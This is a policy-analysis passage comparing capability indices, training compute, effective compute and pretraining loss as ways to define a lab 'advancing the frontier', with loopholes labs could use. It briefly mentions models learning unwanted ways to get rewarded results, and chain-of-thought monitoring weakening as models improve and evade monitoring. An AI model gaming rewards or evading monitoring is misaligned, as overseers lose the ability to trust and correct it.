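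By 17 November, Fable 5.2 no longer led the ECI alone. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described the two models as joint leaders, with roughly equal scores. Both had beaten the old high of 169 by about the same amount. But the baseline had risen to 174 by the time OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so if advancing the frontier requires a margin of a point or more, only Anthropic could have done it. If the launches had come in the opposite order, only OpenAI could have. OpenAI had very likely finished or nearly finished its model by 9 November, so Fable 5.2's lead over all models then in existence may have been close to zero.

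Another possible baseline is human ability. Hong tried both models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and neither met Epoch's standard for its employees. A condition that barred a lab from exceeding that standard would have allowed both releases.

### A new high or a break in the trend

A record benchmark score is weak evidence that anything unusual has happened. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, a leading lab that releases a model every few months will often set a record even if progress is no faster than before. Someone worried about speed might therefore want to allow records that follow the existing trend and forbid only those that break above it.

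Ho and colleagues built a test for such a break. They fitted two straight lines to the scores of frontier models, used a program to find the date at which the lines meet, and compared the slopes. They counted a break as an acceleration if the second slope was at least twice the first. On real data, the break came in April 2024, when the slope rose 1.95-fold, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, just short of the threshold. Epoch AI later found a 90% acceleration at the same date and linked it to the rise of reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning. So one of the largest changes in recent AI development would not have broken a promise that forbade only a doubling of the trend.

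The test also raises many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. When there was a real doubling, the test usually needed two or three months of new models to detect it. This delay is a serious problem for a condition on releases, because customers would already have had the model for that long.

Fable 5.2 scored above what Epoch's pre-GPT-6 Astra trend for reasoning models predicted. Anthropic's best released model had scored 161 in June, so the company gained about 13 points in five months, while the overall trend would have given about 6. Two scores can't establish a steeper trend, though, and these two may come from different editions of the index. Fable 5.2 could be the start of such a trend or just an unusually good model.

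A slope also describes the whole field, so if the frontier bends upwards after several labs adopt the same technique, the index can't show which of them was responsible. This makes it a poor basis for accusing one company, though it can still serve as a warning. Anthropic uses the slope of a capability index in its own risk evaluations, and Ho and colleagues recommend their test for much the same purpose, which is to flag a possible acceleration so that people can look for other evidence. A false alarm in that setting leads to some unnecessary investigation, whereas in a restraint condition it could stop a release.

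### Room left to argue

A lab can choose the index that gives it a favourable verdict. In November 2026 the ECI showed Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra about level. Fable 5.2 was first and Astra second on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on GDPx, their own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. Each ranking has a sensible rationale. Under a promise that didn't name an index in advance, Anthropic could cite GDPx to show that it was not in front, and OpenAI could cite the Intelligence Index to show the same.

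A lab can also get a low score by not trying hard. Launch scores are normally too high instead, since developers may publish the results that flatter their models. Epoch counters this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards that report good and bad results alike. When Ho and colleagues had scores for the same model under several settings, they used the highest. A restraint condition should probably do the same and count the best result that anyone obtains. The lab might object that few customers will ever use the model that way. Fable 5.2's top score on the Intelligence Index took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). The objection has some force if the worry is about products, but much less if it is about what the model could do for someone willing to wait and pay.

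Reasoning budgets create another loophole. A lab could release a model with a low cap on reasoning, pass the test, and raise the cap two months later. Because the weights would be the same, there would be no new release to test. To close this loophole, the condition would have to require a new test after a large change in settings.

Withholding scores is even simpler. Epoch needs at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI score. If a lab gives access only to a few customers and bars them from publishing tests, the model may never get one. A condition could presume that a model without a score has advanced the frontier until the lab supplies the results, which would at least give the lab a reason to cooperate. A very specialised model can also have a low ECI even if it is the best in the world in its field.

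Even complete and honestly reported scores can miss a large change, because most benchmarks measure a model's average accuracy. Kelly and colleagues wanted to measure how reliably a model answers correctly. They grouped their questions into 136 families, each with four close variants of the same task, and ran each question six times. From these runs they estimated the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

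On a single attempt, Fable 5.2 was right 93.4% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 97.8%. On the stricter measure, Fable 5.2, which had the record ECI score, fell to 73.7% and placed ninth, while Astra led with 92.4%. If Fable 5.2's mistakes had been spread evenly and at random, it would have passed only about a third of the families, because small error rates compound over 16 attempts. It did much better because its failures were concentrated on particular questions.

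Ninth place probably understates Fable 5.2's ability for most purposes. The test relies heavily on pictures, where Fable 5.2 did worst, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. They also counted refusals as failures. When they counted refusals and other missing answers as correct, Fable 5.2 rose to 76.9% and eighth place.

The comparison between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra is more important for a restraint condition. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by one point, from 96.8% to 97.8%, while the chance of getting a whole family right every time rose by nine points, from 83.4% to 92.4%, which cut the failure rate by more than half. With a 3-point margin, the newer model would clearly count as an advance if the condition measured reliability, but not if it measured single-attempt accuracy. Reliability is likely to matter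 more to a company deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised.

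## Training compute and effective compute

A benchmark can only score a model that already exists. Developers largely determine training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, before training starts, when they choose the model's size and the amount of data. A lab can therefore commit to a compute limit before it spends any money, and nobody has to argue afterwards about which prompts or reasoning settings to use in testing. But compute is an input, and by late 2026 it had become a rather loose guide to how capable the resulting model would be.

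### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the addition or multiplication of two numbers. For the pretraining of a language model, the usual approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) processed during training. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to about six. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used per token.

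Labs rarely publish N or D, so any estimate of a current model's training compute has to start from a guess. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and were trained on about 60 tokens per active parameter. That makes 27 trillion tokens, so training would have taken 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion, or about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Nesov had previously guessed 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

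The compute estimate fell by a factor of four although the guessed model size fell by less than a third. This is partly because size enters the formula twice, once directly and once through the amount of data. The two estimates lie on opposite sides of 10^26, the threshold in California law, so an outsider using this method could not have determined whether the law applied.

The count also treats all operations alike. A lab can train with numbers stored in 8 bits instead of 16, and by Nesov's figures, Nvidia's new Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. The 8-bit operations are less precise, but each one counts as much toward a compute cap as a 16-bit operation.

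### What the count leaves out

The formula covers pretraining only. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, and the training procedure adjusts the weights according to which ones succeeded. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, training on it takes about six more, and the lab may discard most of the attempts. D does not include these tokens, but a rule can still count the compute used for them. California's threshold includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide.

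Synthetic data and distillation are harder to account for. A lab can have a large model write training text for a smaller one, or use distillation, which trains the smaller model to imitate the larger one's outputs. Either way, the smaller model gains abilities from computation that went into the larger one. Nesov thought Claude Opus 4.8 might be partly a product of distillation from Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model. If so, counting only Opus's own training would miss much of the computation behind it. But if the larger model's training is counted too, every small model distilled from it would have a total at least as high as the larger model's own.

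The count also leaves out failed runs and experiments, which can use far more compute than the run that produces the model. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or under 2% of that quarter's spending. Serving customers accounts for some of the rest, but a lab could evidently do a great deal of research without launching a run that exceeds a cap.

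Models also use compute when they answer. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. For a model with 450 billion active parameters, generating that many tokens takes roughly 3 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the training compute in Nesov's estimate. Adding this to the training total would make no difference to whether a model crosses any compute threshold, even though the token budget determined whether the models could do the task.

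### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, much like the British definition of 2023. Compute is only a stand-in for capability, and a developer can argue that its model does not pose the risks that the presumption implies. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained on a broad data set with more than 10^26 operations, without comparing its capabilities to those of other models.

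Neither law forbids a developer from crossing its threshold. In Europe, the developer of such a model must, among other things, test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, developers over the compute threshold must publish a transparency report, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The bill sets no particular standard for what these documents describe. A lab that trains the tenth-best model in the world with 2 × 10^26 operations has the same duties as one that trains the best with the same amount. These thresholds select models for attention, and using one to define advancing the frontier would be a mistake.

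A fixed threshold also goes out of date. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates so that "frontier model" keeps applying to models at the frontier. Orrick expected too many models to cross the threshold as computing got cheaper. It now seems that the threshold can also miss some of the best models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made this point in December 2026. He said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25.

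A restraint condition could instead use a relative threshold, such as "no training run larger than the largest known run". This at least resembles a promise not to lead, and nobody has to revise a number as the industry grows. If only one lab makes the promise, its limit rises whenever a rival does a larger run, but if every lab makes it, the limit stays fixed.

The word "known" weakens the promise. Labs normally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so the baseline would usually be an estimate, and McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute. If the largest real run was 7.3 × 10^25 but everyone believed Nesov's earlier figure of 3 × 10^26, a lab could train with four times as much compute as anyone ever had and still keep its promise.

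### Effective compute

Even with perfect records, equal amounts of compute do not produce equal models, because developers keep finding better training methods. Effective compute is an attempt to correct for this. It multiplies the actual compute C by the gain in algorithmic efficiency A since a reference date:

E = C × A

If methods have become six times as efficient, then A is 6, and one operation now does what used to take six. Suppose a lab trains a model in January with 10^26 FLOP and another a year later with three times as much, using methods that are six times as efficient. The second model has 3 × 6 = 18 times the effective compute of the first, equivalent to 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP with the earlier methods.

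Efficiency gains also weaken a fixed cap on training compute. Suppose a lab may never use more than 10^26 FLOP in a run and efficiency rises sixfold each year. After two years, the lab could comply with the cap and still train a model equivalent to one that would have taken 10^26 × 6 × 6 = 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP at the start, or 36 times the cap. To hold effective compute constant, the cap would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period.

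A margin in effective compute has to be a ratio because gains multiply. In an example from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), normal progress over a period triples both compute and efficiency, so effective compute grows ninefold. Twice as much progress in the same period would mean 81-fold growth (nine times nine), not 18-fold.

The same arithmetic roughly shows how much growth in effective compute a cap on ordinary compute can miss. If compute triples and efficiency rises sixfold, efficiency accounts for about 62% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment, attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms. On either estimate, a lab that stopped increasing the size of its runs could keep improving its models at more than half the usual pace, at least until it ran out of better methods.

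### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers can't observe A directly, so they estimate it from how much less compute later models need to reach a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year, while earlier estimates were nearer threefold. Estimates of how much less compute later developers need to match an existing model can be as high as 60-fold, but these depend heavily on a few starting models that many people believe were inefficient for their time. It is easier to improve on an unusually inefficient model than on the best available method, so the highest figures are a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

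Still, the remaining range is wide enough to change whether a model counts as advancing the frontier. In the table, the invented lab Birch has the best model, which it trained with 10^26 FLOP. A year later, its rival Alder trains a model with half as much compute. The last two columns show whether Alder's model advances the frontier if that requires more than twice, or more than four times, the effective compute of Birch's.

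| Assumed yearly efficiency gain | Alder's effective compute | Ratio to Birch | Advance at a twofold margin? | Advance at a fourfold margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^25 | 0.5 | No | No |
| 3-fold | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 | No | No |
| 6-fold | 3 × 10^26 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 60-fold | 3 × 10^27 | 30 | Yes | Yes |

Alder would prefer the threefold estimate and its critics the sixfold one, and both could cite serious work. Errors also compound, so after two years the two estimates would give ninefold and 36-fold increases.

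A may not have a single value. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help large training runs more than small ones. In one hypothetical example, a technique multiplies effective compute by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25. A lab that measured the technique only in small test runs could truthfully report almost no gain, then use it in a large run and get four times the effective compute. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months at roughly their current scale, which would limit the error. A restraint condition would have to require such measurements, because a lab trying to stay under a limit has a reason to measure at the scale where the gain is smallest.

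The published estimates also describe the field as a whole. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家. If that is right, an industry average would understate its effective compute. A judge would need the lab's own measurements, which are among its most valuable secrets. The outside evaluator METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A judge with similar access could publish a verdict on effective compute but might not be able to publish the calculation behind it.

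### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic once used effective compute to decide when to test its models, though not to limit what it could build. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required a new round of evaluations after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months, to find out whether a model was approaching a dangerous level of ability before it got there. The policy therefore measured the increase from Anthropic's own last assessed model, and a large jump required testing regardless of what rivals had done.

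The time limit existed because a model can improve a lot after pretraining with little extra compute. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold figure but extended the time limit to six months, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed work. The company had also finished its most recent evaluations three days late. A critic quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong discussion of the new version, objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether either condition had been met. The critic wanted a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months.

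How often the fourfold condition would apply depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows 18-fold a year, it quadruples in a little under six months, so the fourfold condition and the time limit are reached at about the same time. At ninefold a year, quadrupling takes between seven and eight months, and the time limit comes first. If a lab stopped increasing its compute and relied on efficiency gains of sixfold a year, quadrupling would take a little over nine months.

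Anthropic's policy no longer contains this trigger. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, in force from 8 July, requires a risk report every three to six months, with no compute condition. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. This test is more sensitive to improvements that compute would miss, but the policy doesn't quantify "significantly", so outsiders can't calculate whether a model meets it.

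### Frontier models under 10^26 FLOP

The best evidence against raw compute as a measure came on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to an OpenAI proposal for pacing AI by pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress and concluded that training compute had become an insufficient indicator of capability. backslashN added, citing a clarification by McCandlish, that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

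A condition that defined advancing the frontier as training with more than 10^26 FLOP would have classified those models as not advancing it. A low FLOP count therefore doesn't prove that a lab has avoided advancing the frontier.

The disclosure covers only "most" models, and Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting it. Nesov could only guess which Claude models fell below that line. Compute may therefore still separate the largest models from the rest. Outsiders also cannot check the numbers, and Anthropic would benefit from a reputation for efficiency. On the other hand, the company's conclusion was inconvenient for it. McCandlish expected a 10^25 threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, but still thought it reasonable.

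There are still good reasons to keep compute in a restraint condition. A lab knows how much compute it plans to use before training, so a judge can object in time. The lab can't lower that figure by trying less hard on a test. A large run is also hard to hide because it needs many chips for months. Nesov's revised estimate for Opus, for example, implies about 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Limiting compute may also slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes with 50% success. Both time horizons and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper treats part of the investment in compute as going into finding better algorithms, and derives that growth in time horizons must be proportional to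 growth in compute. If so, the calculation above underestimates how much a cap would slow progress, because it assumes that sixfold efficiency gains continue under a frozen cap.

But their result concerns compute in general, whereas a cap on the size of a single training run would still let the lab use the rest of its compute for experiments. The model also excludes, by assumption, a runaway in which AI improves its own software without more hardware. McCandlish worried about a similar possibility, that progress could speed up as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs do not get much bigger.

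Secrecy also gets easier with time. backslashN thought the disclosure was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because dangerous models might soon need less compute than anyone monitors. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Nesov estimated that new training methods cut the compute needed by about a factor of three, so a model at the level of Fable 5 that had originally needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP would still need 10^26. That answer is fair for 2026, but it won't hold for long if efficiency keeps improving. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a training run that needs 25,000 chips would need about 4,200 after one year and 700 after two, and a cluster of 700 chips is much easier to conceal.

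*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) avoids some of these problems by limiting research instead of training runs. It proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute, that an independent auditor verify the figures, and that companies then shift compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In its sample disclosure, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research. The paper roughly estimates that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

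Such a cap would count the failed runs and small experiments that a limit on the final model leaves out. It would suit a promise about the speed of progress better than one about who has the strongest model, since a lab could stay under 15% and still lead. The auditor would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research, because a lab that trains a stronger model to study its safety could plausibly classify the run as either capabilities or safety research.

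## Pretraining loss as a shared measure

A cap on training compute does not account for improvements in how well a lab uses its chips. Pretraining loss reflects many of them, because it measures how well a model predicts unseen text, regardless of how much compute its training used. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a measure that all developers could share and published OpenAI's figures. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and argued that loss alone would make a poor limit.

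### Calculating loss and perplexity

A base model, meaning a model that has finished pretraining but not post-training, assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To measure its loss, a tester takes text that the model did not see in training and checks how much probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for each token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

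L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

L is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity. Perplexity is its exponential, e^L.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three tokens of a text. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss, which is their average, is about 0.77 and the perplexity is about 2.15. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Because lower is better, a model crosses a limit when its loss falls below it.

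Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data. Predicting is equivalent to compressing, since a good predictor only has to store the parts of a text that it fails to predict. To predict the next line of an unfamiliar program well, a model needs some grasp of what the program is for.

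### Tokens, bytes and training data

Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, GPT-3 has about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. Because tokenizers differ, loss per token is misleading for comparing models. Suppose two invented labs, Alder and Birch, test their models on the same 12 bytes of code, and each model gives the whole snippet a probability of 0.1. The total surprise is −ln 0.1, or 2.30, for both models. But Alder's tokenizer cuts the snippet into three tokens and Birch's cuts it into four, so Alder reports a loss of 0.77 per token and Birch reports 0.58.

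Dividing by the number of bytes removes the discrepancy. Both models then have a loss of 0.19 per byte, because the snippet is 12 bytes long however a lab cuts it up.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this difference was easy and that the company had not made a specific proposal. They are right that the arithmetic is easy, but someone still has to write the adjustment into the rule.

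Choosing the text is a harder problem. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, even if it is no more capable at anything else. For this reason, when Patel and Han (2026) compared small models trained on datasets from different years in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they mostly used multiple-choice tests instead of loss on a fixed text, accepting noisier results. A shared limit would need a text that no lab had trained on, and the judge would have to keep it secret.

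No such text is in use yet. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. No one could therefore currently check a promise to stay behind a rival's loss. A fixed limit is easier because each lab could have its own number on its own scale, but the labs would have to agree that the numbers were equally strict.

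### OpenAI's curve and the proposed common limits

OpenAI measured its base models on a held-out sample of its internal code. The table gives the approximate values from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), along with the perplexity calculated from each.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
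| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| A newer model, probably GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| A future model | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further "transformative capabilities" |

The curve also includes an unreleased internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

Pachocki does not know what a model with a pretraining loss between 0.68 and 0.70 will be able to do, and says that developers may not be testing for it. This is worrying because soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

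Under the proposal, developers would agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to attack the safety arguments for them, by the time anyone first uses them. The proposal also calls for successive "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get less reliable as models improve.

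Pachocki's proposal only partly specifies a restraint condition. It has a measure and a fixed baseline, but he gives no number for the first limit and doesn't say who would judge compliance. The limits apply to development, so the trigger appears to be training, but a lab could dispute whether it crosses a limit during a run or only when it keeps the finished model. The proposal also restrains different behaviour from the promise people attributed to Anthropic. It would bind every lab equally, and a lab could lead all the others without breaking it.

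KIberblick notes that Pachocki concedes several weaknesses in the measure. Labs measure loss on different data, and a loss figure does not show which tasks a model can do. Reasoning at length makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss. Loss also has a floor above zero, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. Near it, a small drop could mean a big improvement. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes about 38% of the error that a model could still eliminate, but if the floor is 0.30, the same drop removes only 13%.

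Researchers have long disputed how loss relates to task performance. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues write in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) that scaling researchers have traditionally focused on proxies such as loss because they considered predictions of task performance unreliable. The paper's experiments found that a simple formula could describe accuracy on several popular tasks directly from the training budget, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed the same. If that holds for frontier models, a lab could set a limit on forecast task performance without using loss.

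### The sharp fall in 2026

METR researchers analysed OpenAI's figures within two days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of 13 models, leaving out the unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new slope, compared with more than two and a half years at the old one. How soon a limit at 0.70 would constrain OpenAI therefore depends on a line that METR fitted to less than a year of data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR estimates an acceleration of roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

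Some doubts concern the measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a worry that OpenAI did not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also admits that its held-out sample is small. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. He also objected that recent models train on more code, which would improve their scores on a code test in particular. Mowshowitz doubted that the shape was an artefact but allowed that it was possible. A tokenizer change in 2024 could distort the early part of the curve, but it would not explain a steep fall that began two years later.

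In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) raises a more serious challenge, accepting the numbers but disputing their cause. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing capacity that it already had. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless another proves better.

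OpenAI's loss before the break supports gw's account. Mowshowitz observed that it barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and at that rate OpenAI would need another year and a half to get from 0.76 to 0.70. Whether a developer was accelerating or catching up matters a great deal for forecasting, but not for applying a fixed limit, because a model at 0.70 predicts code equally well either way.

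Epoch's capability index and METR's own show no matching break, according to Techkoll. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which they can use freely in both indices. Progress in that skill can raise scores while loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they relied on that skill and on lower loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

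### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objections to using it as a limit are that it does not measure what reinforcement learning adds, that labs can shift the number, and that a cap would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's evidence on reinforcement learning comes from both companies. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. oaoage also reproduces figures for four OpenAI models:

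| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. If Anthropic's index rises at about the same rate as Epoch's, that is roughly a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four and still scored 12 points below o3. A limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

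Four models are a small sample, but a longer record supports the same conclusion. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's index came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's scores did not accelerate until late 2025. OpenAI's scores were therefore rising about twice as fast as before while its loss hardly changed. In 2026, loss fell steeply with no visible break in the indices. Pretraining loss is hard to defend as the only limit, since either loss or the pace of index scores can change without the other.

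Labs can shift the measured loss by changing how they set up the training run or format the test. Kaplan's worry about incentives applies even to labs that measure honestly. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model may learn to get them in ways its developers did not want. If a cap leaves reinforcement learning as the main way to improve models, labs will do more of it, and the resulting models could be more dangerous than those the cap prevented.

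Kaplan would instead track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others and to keep working with outside evaluators. A few days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic said it preferred capability tests but didn't name a concrete one. Kaplan's list is a partial answer, though the ability to evade monitoring is much harder to quantify than loss.

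### Progress at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples show that models can improve without a lower loss, but not how fast they would keep improving under a cap. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Their release dates run from January 2025 to July 2026, and their sizes from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss, adjusted for its tokenizer, and fitted this equation:

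ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c is the yearly rise in score among models with the same loss. It is estimated at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. This is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight scores rose over the reasoning era, with an interval of 35% to 75%. With loss fixed for two years, the equation predicts a gain of about 14 points, compared with about 27 on the open-weight trend.

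The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov also tested web text, code and miscellaneous data separately, using only material from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and got similar results each time. This weakens Ord's objection to measuring on code. The models' losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a shared test.

Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result transfers to closed labs, which is far from certain. Developers of open-weight models can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so some of their gains at a fixed loss may come from those models. The leading labs have no stronger models to train on. On the other hand, a lab under a cap would move its researchers and chips to post-training and longer reasoning, the only ways left to improve its models. No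 developer in Ivanov's sample had that incentive, so progress under a real cap could be faster than 52% of the trend.

The equation also can't measure the largest known jump at a fixed loss, which came from introducing reasoning, because all 19 models in the sample already used it. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025), about three times Ivanov's yearly figure. Another invention that large would make a loss limit nearly irrelevant for a year or more.

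### What a lab could do beneath the limit

A loss limit would stop a lab from building a much better base model, whether through more chips, better data or a better design. In Patel and Han's small experiments, improvements between 2019 and 2025 made pretraining 12 times as efficient through data and 3.7 times as efficient through models. They caution that better data may matter less for larger models. Still, a loss limit would cover both kinds of progress, and a lab can measure loss during a run and stop before reaching the limit.

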